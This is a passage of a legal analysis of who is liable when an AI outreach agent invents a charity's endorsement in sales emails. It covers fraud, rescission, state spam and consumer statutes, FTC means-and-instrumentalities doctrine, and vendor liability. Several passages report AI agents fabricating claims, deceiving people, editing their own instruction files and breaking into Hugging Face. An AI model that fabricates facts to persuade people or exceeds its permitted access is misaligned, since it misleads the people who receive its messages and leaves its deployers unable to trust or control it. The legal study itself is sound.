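Heifer International would have a weaker claim over the AI Village emails. It is a well-known charity, and the agents used its name to promote their benefits screener, tying it closely to something they offered. In the Second Circuit, a free screener would probably count as a service. But Sage could argue that its agents were part of a research project and that the screener did not compete with anything Heifer provides. These arguments would help Sage more in the Ninth Circuit.

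A free trial counted as commercial in Cohere because Cohere hoped to turn its users into paying customers. That reasoning does not help the named organization's claim here, because Sage was not trying to sell the screener to anyone. A false advertising claim would be harder still, since it requires commercial advertising or promotion, and the dilution provisions exclude noncommercial uses of a mark.

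Heifer would also have trouble proving that an appreciable number of charities were likely to be confused, because most of the emails never arrived. It would need to find charities that had read the claim.

Even if Heifer won, a court would have no profits from the screener to award, and Heifer's own losses would be hard to prove. An injunction would add little now that Sage has told its agents not to send unsolicited emails. Heifer's most useful remedy would be a correction sent to the charities that received the false claim.

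## What the recipients of the message can claim

Buyers misled by a supplier cannot sue under the Lanham Act, and only the government can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act. The charities that received Larkspur's emails must therefore rely on the law of fraud, negligence and contract, or on state statutes. These claims differ mainly in what a charity has to prove about Larkspur's state of mind. Fraud is the hardest to prove, while a charity that only wants its money back may not have to show that Larkspur knew about the false claim.

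### Fraud when no person knew

A charity suing for fraud must prove that Larkspur made a false statement of material fact with scienter and meant the charity to rely on it. The charity must also prove that it justifiably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Scienter is the main obstacle when an AI agent wrote the emails, though it would be easy to prove if Dana, the hypothetical salesperson, had written them after reading Harbour Relief's refusal.

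Under section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier summary by the American Law Institute, speakers have scienter if they know or believe that a statement is false, lack the confidence in it that they express, or know that they don't have the basis they imply for it. The charities' best argument relies on the third of these. "Harbour Relief has validated our tool" implies that someone at Larkspur learned this from Harbour Relief, and Larkspur's managers knew that nobody checked what the emails claimed. A manager who signs a stack of letters without reading them is in a similar position.

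Larkspur would answer that its managers did not know the emails mentioned Harbour Relief, so they could not have known that they lacked a basis for the claim. It would add that recklessness in fraud means disregarding the risk that a particular statement is false. Sending unread emails while knowing only that AI systems make mistakes in general would then be careless at most. This seems the better reading on the original facts, because otherwise a company would commit fraud almost every time it sent unread AI text that contained an error.

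That answer could fail if the facts were slightly different. If a manager had told the agent to mention well-known charities that use the tool, when none did, a person would have asked for a claim that could only be false. A manager who had caught the agent inventing a customer and let it carry on would also look reckless.

A charity could instead argue that Larkspur as a whole knew enough. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), a securities fraud case, the Seventh Circuit imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. It reasoned that a court could infer scienter without identifying a particular executive, because officials who knew the real figure would have approved such a dramatic announcement. Larkspur's claim was just as easy to refute from its own records, but nobody there approved the emails, so the inference fails. The Fifth Circuit is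 stricter. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), it looked for an individual official who had the necessary state of mind and who made, approved or contributed to the statement.

A court could also examine the programmer's state of mind. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what the program's owner knew. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program up to the time of the trades. Blycha and colleagues object that this approach requires the algorithm's output to closely match what a human intended, which courts cannot assume with complex AI agents. No programmer intended the sentence about Harbour Relief, so this approach would probably clear Larkspur.

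A court could also treat the agent itself as dishonest and impute its knowledge to Larkspur, as the employee theory allows. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives some support for this, arguing that scholars can no longer describe AI agents as machines that merely respond to their programming, because agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. But the ability to deceive does not prove that a particular false statement was meant to deceive. Opus 4.1's working text in the AI Village, for example, contained no plan to mislead anyone.

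Criminal law has the same gap. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* predicts that this gap will cause problems for prosecutors and courts. Its hypothetical example is a struggling hospital that lets an AI agent choose billing codes and submit the invoices.

Under the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favor, recipients would in practice sue for something other than fraud. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, moved in a similar direction in July 2026 when it concluded that private law can generally handle non-deliberate harm from AI through contract, negligence and professional duty. Blycha and colleagues note that the taskforce left open how liability works for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks autonomously.

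Fraud becomes a realistic claim once a manager at Larkspur finds the false statement. If the manager keeps quiet and a charity renews its subscription for a second year, a person at Larkspur has knowingly let the charity rely on a falsehood. Under section 551 of the same Restatement, someone who learns that an earlier statement was untrue must correct it before the other side completes the transaction. The renewal is a new transaction, so the charity could sue over the second $5,000 even if Larkspur did not obtain the first by fraud.

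The charity would still have to prove its loss. Courts often measure this as the difference between what the buyer paid and what the product was worth. If the screener works well and is worth $5,000 a year, the charity may have lost nothing on this measure, even though it would never have signed up without the lie. Courts can award punitive damages for fraud, but they are unlikely to do so when no person meant to deceive anyone.

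### Negligent misrepresentation

Negligent misrepresentation does not require proof of scienter. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business that supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions is liable if it did not take reasonable care over that information and the recipient lost money by justifiably relying on it.

Lack of care is easy to prove, since nobody at Larkspur read the emails or the replies. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists negligent misrepresentation among the legal doctrines that fit harm from AI agents, for example when a lawyer files a ChatGPT-written brief without knowing where its contents came from. The paper proposes judging an agent's design by features such as "verification gates", which hold back certain actions until someone has checked them. An expert can check the code and logs for such a gate, so a charity could show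 that Larkspur had none without explaining why the model invented the claim.

Causation is also simpler here than much writing about AI suggests, because a charity only has to connect the email to its own decision to subscribe. If a manager forwarded the email to the board with a note about Harbour Relief, that would be excellent evidence. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes a common view among scholars that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing ideas of causation. That may be true of some accidents.

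The charity would find it harder to show a relationship that justified its trust. In *Kimmell v. Schaefer* (1996), New York's highest court held that only people with special expertise or in a position of confidence and trust can be liable. The defendant, a company's chief financial officer, had personally reassured investors about its projections. A cold email from an unknown software company creates no such relationship. Moffatt, by contrast, was a consumer asking about fares on Air Canada's website, and the tribunal based the duty of care on that commercial relationship. Illinois courts generally require the defendant to be in the business of supplying information to guide others, which excludes most sellers describing their own products.

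Reliance is also harder to prove than in a fraud case. A careless speaker can often argue that the victim should have investigated, while a fraudster usually cannot, and a court may reduce or deny damages if the charity was careless too. One call to Harbour Relief would have shown that the claim was false. The damages are also narrower, since section 552B covers actual losses but not the profit or benefit the charity expected from the deal.

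### Undoing the contract

The three paying charities have a simpler remedy. Under section 164 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can avoid a contract if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation by the other side led it to agree and it was justified in relying on the statement. A material misrepresentation is enough even if it was innocent. New York's highest court applied the same principle in *Seneca Wire v. A.B. Leach* (1928), where it allowed a buyer to cancel without proof that the seller knew its statement was false.

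Cancelling a contract in this way is called rescission. The charity has to show that the email made a false claim, that the claim would probably influence a reasonable buyer, and that it contributed substantially to the charity's own decision. The claim does not have to be the only reason for signing. A charity that subscribed mainly because the tool was good and cheap might still not have done so without Harbour Relief's supposed approval. The charity does not have to prove scienter, carelessness, a special relationship or that the tool was worth less than it paid.

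The buyer's failure to check is a much weaker defense against rescission. Under section 172, a buyer's fault in not discovering the truth defeats rescission only if the buyer failed to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. A manager who believed a plausible claim in a sales email meets that standard.

Larkspur could argue that the misrepresentation was not its own because the software malfunctioned. Even if a court accepted this, section 164 also covers misrepresentations by someone outside the contract. The buyer can still cancel unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the misrepresentation, and either gave value or relied materially on the deal. Larkspur gave value by supplying the tool, so the dispute would be over whether it had reason to know. Larkspur would struggle to deny that it did, with a refusal in its own mailbox. The section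 was written with human third parties in mind, but a court would have little reason to give Larkspur a better defense because the third party was its own software.

Rescission puts both sides back where they started, as far as possible. The charity gets its payment back and owes nothing more, but it must stop using the screener and may have to pay for the use it has had. If a charity paid $5,000 and used the screener for three months, a court might value that use at a quarter of the price, or $1,250, and order Larkspur to refund $3,750. The charity could dispute that deduction by arguing that it got little from the screener and would not otherwise have bought it. If none of the three charities owed anything for use, Larkspur would have to return the full $15,000. Staff time spent setting up the screener is harder to recover.

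A charity can lose the right to cancel if it continues with the contract after learning the truth. If it keeps screening clients with the tool for six months and then asks for a refund, a court will probably treat it as having accepted the contract, so it should write to Larkspur promptly. A charity that has not yet paid can refuse to pay and raise the misrepresentation as a defense if Larkspur sues.

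Larkspur's subscription terms might also state that the customer relied on nothing outside the written contract. Courts differ on how much protection such a clause gives, especially when it is standard wording that doesn't mention endorsements. For sums this small, the clause may be less of an obstacle than the cost of a lawyer, though small claims courts can reduce that cost. California's small claims courts can order rescission, and a $5,000 claim by an organization is within their limit.

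### State laws on deceptive practices

All states have laws against deceptive business practices, and many explicitly prohibit false claims of support. The Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a model law from the 1960s that about a dozen states have adopted in some form, prohibits representing that goods or services have a "sponsorship" or "approval" that they lack. It also covers a person who falsely claims an affiliation or connection. A false claim of being "validated" falls under the approval wording, and a false claim of partnership falls under the affiliation wording.

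The uniform act is more useful to Harbour Relief than to the recipients. Anyone likely to suffer damage can ask for an injunction, even if they don't compete with the sender, and they don't have to prove lost money or intent to deceive. But the act doesn't provide for damages, and a recipient that has already bought the tool gains little from an order against future emails. Harbour Relief could recover its lawyers' fees only if Larkspur willfully engaged in the practice and knew it was deceptive.

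Texas offers buyers more through its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which uses nearly the same words about sponsorship, approval and affiliation and lets a "consumer" recover economic losses and get back money paid. A corporation counts as a consumer if it seeks or buys goods or services, unless it is a business consumer with assets of $25 million or more. A small charity in Texas could therefore sue Larkspur. It would have to show that it relied on the false claim, but not that Larkspur knew the claim was false. A court can award up to three times the economic loss if the seller acted knowingly, and a buyer who wins recovers attorney's fees. Harbour Relief could not sue under the Act, because it was not trying to buy anything from Larkspur.

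Other states exclude business buyers. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act also prohibits false claims of sponsorship or approval, but it protects only individuals who buy for personal, family or household purposes. A charity considering a lawsuit should first check how its state defines a consumer.

State attorneys general can act for businesses that do not sue. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Company to pay more than $520K over allegations of deceptive solicitations* describes a settlement with Registrar Agency LLC, which allegedly sent Washington businesses more than 190,000 mailings that looked like government bills. The company agreed to pay more than $520,000, or a little under $3 per mailing. At that rate, Larkspur's 40 emails would cost it about $110, so the settlement is better evidence that business recipients count than of how much Larkspur might pay.

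### Appeals for donations

If Larkspur were a charity asking for donations, many consumer statutes would not help recipients who donated, because they had bought nothing. The FTC's Impersonation Rule may not cover them either. State laws on charitable solicitation fill part of this gap. Pennsylvania, for example, prohibits fundraisers from misleading people into believing that someone endorses an appeal without that person's written consent. When an AI agent invents an endorsement, no written consent exists, so the violation is easy to prove.

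State attorneys general or charity regulators usually enforce these laws. A material misrepresentation can undo a gift as well as a contract, so a donor can also ask for the money back, though someone who gave $50 is unlikely to bother.

The First Amendment makes it harder to punish mistakes in fundraising than in advertising. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court let Illinois sue fundraisers who had allegedly lied about how much of each donation would reach a veterans' charity. The Court was reassured that Illinois had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead donors. A state that tried to fine a charity for a claim its AI agent made up might face a constitutional objection if no person knew of the claim, but an order to correct the appeal would be easier to defend.

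### The federal law on commercial email

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 (United States Code, *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing*, 2022) regulates emails whose primary purpose is to promote a commercial product or service, including emails to organizations. It required Larkspur's emails to include a postal address and a way to refuse further messages. An agent writing free-form emails could easily leave out either.

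The Act forbids materially false header information, which covers the "from" line, the address and the routing data. Larkspur's agent wrote in Larkspur's name, so it did not break this rule. If the agent had put "Harbour Relief" in the "from" line, the header would probably have been unlawful.

A separate rule bars a company from sending a commercial email with actual or fairly implied knowledge that the subject line would probably mislead a reasonable recipient about a material fact regarding the message's contents or subject matter. The FTC Act's civil penalty provision has the same wording on implied knowledge, so the dispute over Harbour Relief's unread refusal would arise here too. Larkspur could also argue that its subject line accurately described the email's contents, since both claimed that Harbour Relief had validated the tool. A court could reject this argument because the email's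 subject matter was the tool, and the subject line misled readers about it. Congress also tied the rule to the FTC's usual criteria for deception, which makes this broader reading more likely.

The Act defines a sender as a person who initiates an email that promotes that person's own product. Initiating includes paying or inducing "another person" to send the email. Larkspur counts as the sender without that extension, because software is not another person and Larkspur originated the emails itself. If Larkspur had hired an outreach agency, both companies could have initiated the emails, but only Larkspur would be the sender.

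Recipients cannot sue under CAN-SPAM. The FTC enforces it, and specialized regulators enforce it against businesses such as banks. A violation is treated as a violation of an FTC rule, so it can lead to civil penalties. State officials can seek up to $250 per email sent to their residents. Internet access providers can sue over a pattern of misleading subject lines. To get an injunction, the FTC and the states do not have to prove that the sender knew the subject line was misleading.

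The FTC can bring charges under CAN-SPAM and Section 5 together, as it did against a defendant involved in marketing a work-at-home program through false celebrity endorsements and made-up reviews attributed to news organizations (FTC, 2019). The defendant settled without admitting the allegations. Section 5 is the FTC's main tool against false claims in the body of an email, which CAN-SPAM's subject-line rule does not cover.

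The CAN-SPAM Act overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception." It leaves general state contract and tort law in place, so it does not block the charities' claims for fraud or rescission.

### Washington's rule on subject lines

Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act lets recipients sue over false subject lines without proving any loss. In *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court held that the statute covers any false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email. Old Navy had argued that it prohibited only subject lines that disguised an advertisement as something else. The case involved two customers who complained about emails announcing discounts that supposedly ended that day but continued afterwards.

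The court treated receipt of the email as the legal injury. It excluded "mere puffery", such as "Best Deals of the Year", because nobody can verify a vague boast. "Harbour Relief is deploying our tool" is not puffery, since Harbour Relief can easily say whether it is true. "Validated" is slightly less precise but is still a claim that a particular event took place. Justice Madsen argued in dissent that the legislature was concerned with disguised spam, and that the majority's reading would often force courts to compare the subject line with the rest of the email.

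Witnesses told Washington legislators that plaintiffs went on to file more than 100 lawsuits in a year, compared with eight against retailers in the statute's first two decades, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) then cut the damages from $500 to $100 per email, or the recipient's actual loss if that is greater. It also made senders liable only if they had actual or fairly implied knowledge that the subject line was false or misleading. The changes apply to every lawsuit begun on or after June 11, 2026, even if the emails were sent earlier.

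Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment changed. DLA Piper thinks the basic structure of the statute is much the same. Arnold & Porter's *Washington State's CEMA Amendment* (2026) calls the knowledge requirement a substantial new hurdle, though it notes that legislators dropped a proposal to require a misleading statement about a material fact. Knowledge may be easy to prove against ordinary retailers, since someone in the marketing department knows when a sale will end. It could decide the case against Larkspur, because no person had read the subject line before it was sent. Before June, a charity would have won by showing that the line was false. Now it must also persuade a court that Larkspur knew this, or that the circumstances implied it knew.

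Companies have also argued that CAN-SPAM overrides Washington's rule. In *Harrison Ma v. Nike, Inc* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, Nike said that states could prohibit only traditional fraud, in which the recipient relies on the lie and suffers a loss. Judge James Robart rejected this because Congress had chosen the broader words "falsity or deception". The Washington State Attorney General's Office also considers the state law valid, since it concerns only falsity and deception. No appeals court had ruled on the point by the end of June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter.

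Federal judges have questioned whether recipients who lost nothing can sue in federal court. Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling* reports that one judge paused suits against Home Depot and Bed Bath & Beyond pending a related appeal, and another sent suits against Macy's and Audible back to state court. A charity suing over one email would probably prefer state court anyway.

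### Larkspur's exposure in Washington and California

California's damages are higher. *Section 17529.5* (2023) of the California Business and Professions Code lets a recipient of an unsolicited commercial email recover $1,000 per unlawful message as well as any actual loss, up to $1 million per incident. The legislature does not appear to have amended the section in 2026. A court must reduce the amount to at most $100 per message if the company had carefully set up procedures to prevent unlawful emails. Larkspur had no such procedures. The reduction is a good reason for deployers to adopt them, since they can lower damages even when they fail to prevent an unlawful email.

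California prohibits subject lines that "a person knows" would be likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about a material fact regarding the email's contents or subject matter. This test is harder to meet than Washington's because it does not mention implied knowledge. An AI agent is not a person, so Larkspur can argue that no person knew anything about these subject lines. It can also repeat the argument that the subject line matched the email. California's higher damages may therefore be harder to win.

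Ten of Larkspur's emails had the false claim in the subject line. The following table shows the most Larkspur would owe if all 10 recipients were in the state concerned and none had suffered a larger actual loss.

| Law | Who could sue | What Larkspur must have known | Maximum for 10 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act | State officials | Actual or fairly implied knowledge | $2,500, or $7,500 if willful |
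| Washington | Recipients | Actual or fairly implied knowledge | $1,000 |
| California | Recipients, email providers, the attorney general | "A person knows" | $10,000 |

The real figure would probably be lower. Washington has about 2 percent of the American population and California about 12 percent, so if the charities were distributed in proportion to population, perhaps one of the 10 would be in California and none in Washington. But California's statute also covers emails sent from California, so a company based there could owe $1,000 for each of the 10. Akerman, a law firm, counts more than 35 states with similar or identical laws, though these vary in their damages and in what a sender must know to be liable.

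The other 30 emails made the same false claim only in the body, which none of these three subject-line rules covers. The Washington Supreme Court rejected Old Navy's argument that it would be absurd for damages to depend on where a lie appears, because the subject line is one of the first things people see when they decide whether to open a message. A charity that received one of the 30 emails can still sue under contract law or a general consumer statute, but it usually has to prove more than that the email arrived. Under Washington's general Consumer Protection Act, for instance, it would have to show an injury to its business or property.

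These amounts are small because Larkspur's campaign was small. If an agent sent the same subject line to 5,000 charities in California, the statutory maximum would reach $1 million.

### When the agent makes phone calls

If Larkspur's agent phoned the charities, the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule would apply to the calls. The rule prohibits sellers and telemarketers from misrepresenting their "affiliation with, or endorsement or sponsorship by" any person or government entity. Since May 2024, its ban on misrepresentations has also covered calls to businesses, which were largely exempt before, so the FTC could act against a false claim about Harbour Relief in a sales call to another charity. The rule has a similar ban for calls asking for donations. That ban applies to for-profit companies that call on behalf of charities, but generally not to charities that make their own calls.

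Recipients can sue under the telemarketing statute only if each has more than $50,000 in actual damages, and a charity that paid Larkspur $5,000 is far below that. It might do better under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts artificial-voice calls to mobile phones and homes. The Federal Communications Commission decided in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, although courts do not have to follow its interpretation. A person who receives an unlawful call without having consented can claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful or knowing, even if everything the agent said was true.

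## When the model provider or software vendor shares the liability

Suppose Larkspur subscribed to an outreach tool that a vendor had built on a model provider's model. The provider trained the model that wrote the false sentence in the 40 emails, and the vendor designed a tool that sent them without asking anyone. But neither company was selling anything to the charities, so most claims against them depend on what they knew or had reason to know about Larkspur's emails.

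### Supplying the means of deception

The FTC can sue a company for giving someone else the means to mislead people, even if the company never dealt with those people itself. This theory, called "means and instrumentalities" liability, comes from *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). Winsted sold clothing with labels that falsely described it as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody because the retailers knew the truth, but the Supreme Court held it responsible because the retailers' customers didn't know the truth.

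*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes how the FTC has traditionally used the theory. The FTC has sued companies whose products were inherently deceptive or had no honest use, such as mislabeled art and the punch boards that shops used for illegal lotteries. It has also sued people who wrote false marketing materials for others to repeat, such as the organizers of pyramid schemes.

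If a product has legitimate uses, the FTC needs proof that the supplier knew or had reason to know about the deception. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a firm that led buyers to think the clockmaker had made the firm's clocks. An appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it knew and did nothing. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), some members of a network of online marketers promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites with made-up customer comments. On a similar principle, the company running the network was liable because it knew about the deception and had the authority to stop it.

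### The Rytr case

The FTC, then chaired by Lina Khan, tried to apply the theory to generative AI in a September 2024 complaint against Rytr. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", one of which was writing testimonials and reviews. A subscriber entered keywords or a product title, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. According to the Federal Register's summary of the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. The drafts contained specific details unrelated to the subscriber's input, so they would almost certainly be false if anyone published them.

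The FTC accused Rytr of giving subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and of unfairly offering a service that could produce unlimited reviews regardless of their accuracy. Rytr settled, and the FTC approved the final order in December 2024 over the dissents of Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. The order banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to, or advertised for, writing reviews or testimonials.

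Ferguson objected mainly that the FTC had not identified a single published review written with Rytr's tool. He thought the tool had an obvious honest use, since a customer could start from its draft and correct any errors before posting a real review. He argued that if possible misuse were enough for liability, the makers of pencils, paper and word processors would be breaking the law too. He wanted proof that Rytr knew it was taking part in someone else's deception. He also thought the case raised First Amendment problems, because the tool helped people speak.

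Ferguson's view later prevailed. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC voted 2-0 to set the Rytr order aside, with Rytr's consent. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this was unusual. The FTC seems to have reopened a final order on its own initiative only once or twice in the previous two decades.

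The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* still accepts that a supplier may be liable if it provides deceptive marketing material that sellers use on consumers, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5. The FTC concluded that the complaint against Rytr had alleged none of these.

### Why an outreach agent is harder to defend than Rytr's tool

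Larkspur's vendor could not use all of Rytr's defenses. The false statements did not remain drafts, because the tool sent them to 40 charities. Ferguson's point about correcting a first draft does not help the vendor either, because the tool was built to send emails without a person editing them. The comparison with pencils is also weaker, because the tool added a customer that Larkspur never mentioned. Larkspur asked for sales emails and the software introduced the falsehood, so the vendor somewhat resembles the manufacturer that attached the false labels in Winsted.

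The vendor would answer that it supplied software, not marketing material, and that the same software writes truthful emails for other customers. Under the instrument theory, the words are Larkspur's, so the FTC would probably have to prove that the vendor knew or had reason to know what Larkspur's agent would do. Knowing that AI models sometimes make things up is unlikely to be enough. The FTC would have a much better case if the vendor's built-in instructions required every agent to mention satisfied customers but supplied no real ones, or if the emails continued after Harbour Relief complained to the vendor.

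The model provider is further removed because it sells a general-purpose model, may never have heard of Larkspur, and did not decide that the emails would go out without anyone reading them first.

The current FTC is unlikely to bring such a case, whatever its legal merits. Skadden thinks the agency has largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do, but still pursues false claims about those products. In April 2025, for example, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tools could make websites comply with accessibility guidelines. A vendor that advertised its agent as never inventing facts would therefore face a greater risk of FTC action over that advertisement than over Larkspur's emails.

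### The proposal to add suppliers to the Impersonation Rule

The FTC also tried to add means-and-instrumentalities liability to the Impersonation Rule, which would have made it easier to obtain refunds and civil penalties from suppliers. Its 2022 draft prohibited providing the means and instrumentalities for impersonation and did not mention knowledge. Many commenters feared that this would make companies strictly liable for customers they knew nothing about, so the FTC left the provision out of the final rule. In March 2024, it proposed a narrower version that would have covered anyone who provides goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for impersonation the rule forbids (Federal Register, 2024). Since the rule treats false endorsement as a kind of false affiliation, this version might have covered the vendor of an outreach tool.

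Supporters argued that many scammers operate abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, but depend on American payment processors and internet companies. Khan wanted the rule to cover AI developers. In a statement quoted in Perkins Coie's *FTC Proposes Rule Addressing Use of AI To Impersonate Individuals* (2024), she argued that the law should not shield the "upstream actors best positioned to halt unlawful use of their tools".

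Technology trade groups replied that the provision would discourage companies from developing useful tools and force them to police their customers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's claim that compliance would cost nothing. NCTA, which represents cable companies, wanted liability only for suppliers that provide something deceptive and actually know its purpose. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, objected that the FTC had no example of a supplier passing on a false statement.

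Perkins Coie points out that the FTC never explained what would give an AI company "reason to know". Every vendor knows that models invent things, so if that knowledge were enough, the standard would come close to strict liability. If the vendor had to know about a particular customer's conduct, it could avoid liability by not looking.

In December 2024, the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not proceed with the provision "at this time". The provision seems unlikely to return soon. In January 2026, the FTC's consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking (Bloomberg Law, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*, 2026).

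For phone calls, the Telemarketing Sales Rule already prohibits substantially assisting someone while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the seller or telemarketer being assisted is breaking certain parts of the rule. Congress authorized this kind of liability for telemarketing, but the FTC Act contains no similar authorization for emails. A vendor of AI calling software therefore has more reason to act on complaints than a vendor of AI email software.

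### Contributory trademark liability

Harbour Relief could sue the suppliers under the Lanham Act for contributing to Larkspur's violation. The leading case is *Inwood v. Ives* (1982). Some pharmacists had put Ives's brand name on generic copies of its drug, and Ives sued the manufacturers of the generics. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable if it intentionally induces someone to infringe a trademark, or continues to supply someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing.

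Courts have extended this test to services, but they interpret "reason to know" narrowly. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), eBay knew that some of its sellers were offering counterfeit Tiffany jewelry. The Second Circuit held that this general knowledge was not enough, because eBay removed listings when Tiffany identified them. The Ninth Circuit also asks whether a service provider directly controls and monitors the means of infringement. A vendor that hosts the agent and sends its emails may well meet this condition, while a provider that only supplies a model has a better argument that it does not.

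Harbour Relief should therefore write to the vendor as well as to Larkspur, with a copy of a false email and its refusal. The vendor would then have specific knowledge. If it kept running the campaign without checking, Harbour Relief would have a plausible claim under Inwood over any later emails. Its claim over the original 40 would be much weaker, because the vendor had no notice of them.

### Product liability and negligence

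Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, expects plaintiffs to argue that some AI agents are defective products. They could say that a vendor should have required human approval for risky actions or warned customers that its agent might invent facts. A court would ask whether a safer design was feasible. In Larkspur's case it was, since the vendor could have held any email that named another organization until someone checked it.

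Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical objects, but some are willing to apply it to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot app for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This distinction could be a problem for Harbour Relief because its complaint is about a sentence, so it would have to focus on the missing approval step.

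A bigger obstacle is that the three paying charities lost only money. Product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property. Under the economic loss rule, which most states follow in some form, a plaintiff usually cannot use product liability or ordinary negligence to recover purely financial losses. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception to the rule, but the vendor and the provider supplied no information of their own to the charities.

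It may also be hard to prove that the product was defective when the vendor supplied it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their own instruction files and memory. If Larkspur's agent had edited its own, the vendor could argue that it had supplied a sound product and that Larkspur's use had changed it. The charities could reply that the product was defective because its design let the agent rewrite its own instructions.

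Two lawsuits against OpenAI may clarify which harms from AI agents are foreseeable. Both were filed after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law non-profit argues OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control. If these theories succeed, plaintiffs may not have to show that anyone predicted an agent's exact act. But OpenAI was running the agents itself, so the suits are more of a warning to deployers like Larkspur than to providers whose customers run the agents.

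### Section 230 and text that nobody else wrote

A supplier might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher or speaker of information that another party provided. People therefore generally cannot sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. Section 230 does not protect anyone who is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

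People who think Section 230 covers AI systems argue that a model only rearranges its training data in response to a user's instructions, much as a search engine builds a summary from web pages. TechFreedom, a technology think tank, objected to the FTC's 2024 proposal on the grounds that the law protects AI tools. Others argue that a model composes new sentences. Nobody had written "Harbour Relief has validated our tool" before the agent did. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not protect AI-generated text, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. No appeals court appears to have decided the issue.

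The opposing argument is stronger here. Section 230 requires a different person or entity to have supplied the information, and the provider would have to name Larkspur as that source. Larkspur supplied a sales target and perhaps a product description, but not the false claim. Because Section 230 also protects users, Larkspur could try the same defense and say that the model provider wrote the emails. A court is unlikely to accept both arguments, because then nobody would be responsible for a sentence that no outsider wrote. Larkspur's argument is particularly weak because it sent the text as its own sales pitch.

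Even if Section 230 did protect AI-generated text, it would not block Harbour Relief's trademark claim, because the law expressly does not apply to intellectual property claims.

### When a vendor is its customer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* offers another way to hold a vendor liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected for all of them. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. Workday argued that it only supplied software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others, which employers traditionally do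 themselves.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. No court appears to have decided yet whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, so the agency theory has survived a motion to dismiss but has not been tested at trial.

The Restatement's objection to treating AI as an agent does not apply to Workday or to Larkspur's vendor, because both are companies. The vendor's tool chose which charities to contact and what to tell them, as a salesperson would, so the vendor is more like Workday than like the maker of a mail-merge program. Agents are liable for their own torts even when they act for someone else. If a court accepted the analogy, Harbour Relief could sue both Larkspur and its vendor.

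However, Lin relied on federal employment statutes that include an employer's agents in their definition of "employer". The Lanham Act and the law of misrepresentation contain no such definition, and a court might decide that the vendor merely rented out software that Larkspur operated. The model provider could make this argument even more easily.

Treating the vendor as an agent could also hurt Larkspur. If one of the vendor's employees read Harbour Relief's refusal while checking the campaign, a court could impute that employee's knowledge to Larkspur. The charities could then point to a person who knew of the refusal, which their fraud claim otherwise lacks.

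### Who deploys an iLands agent

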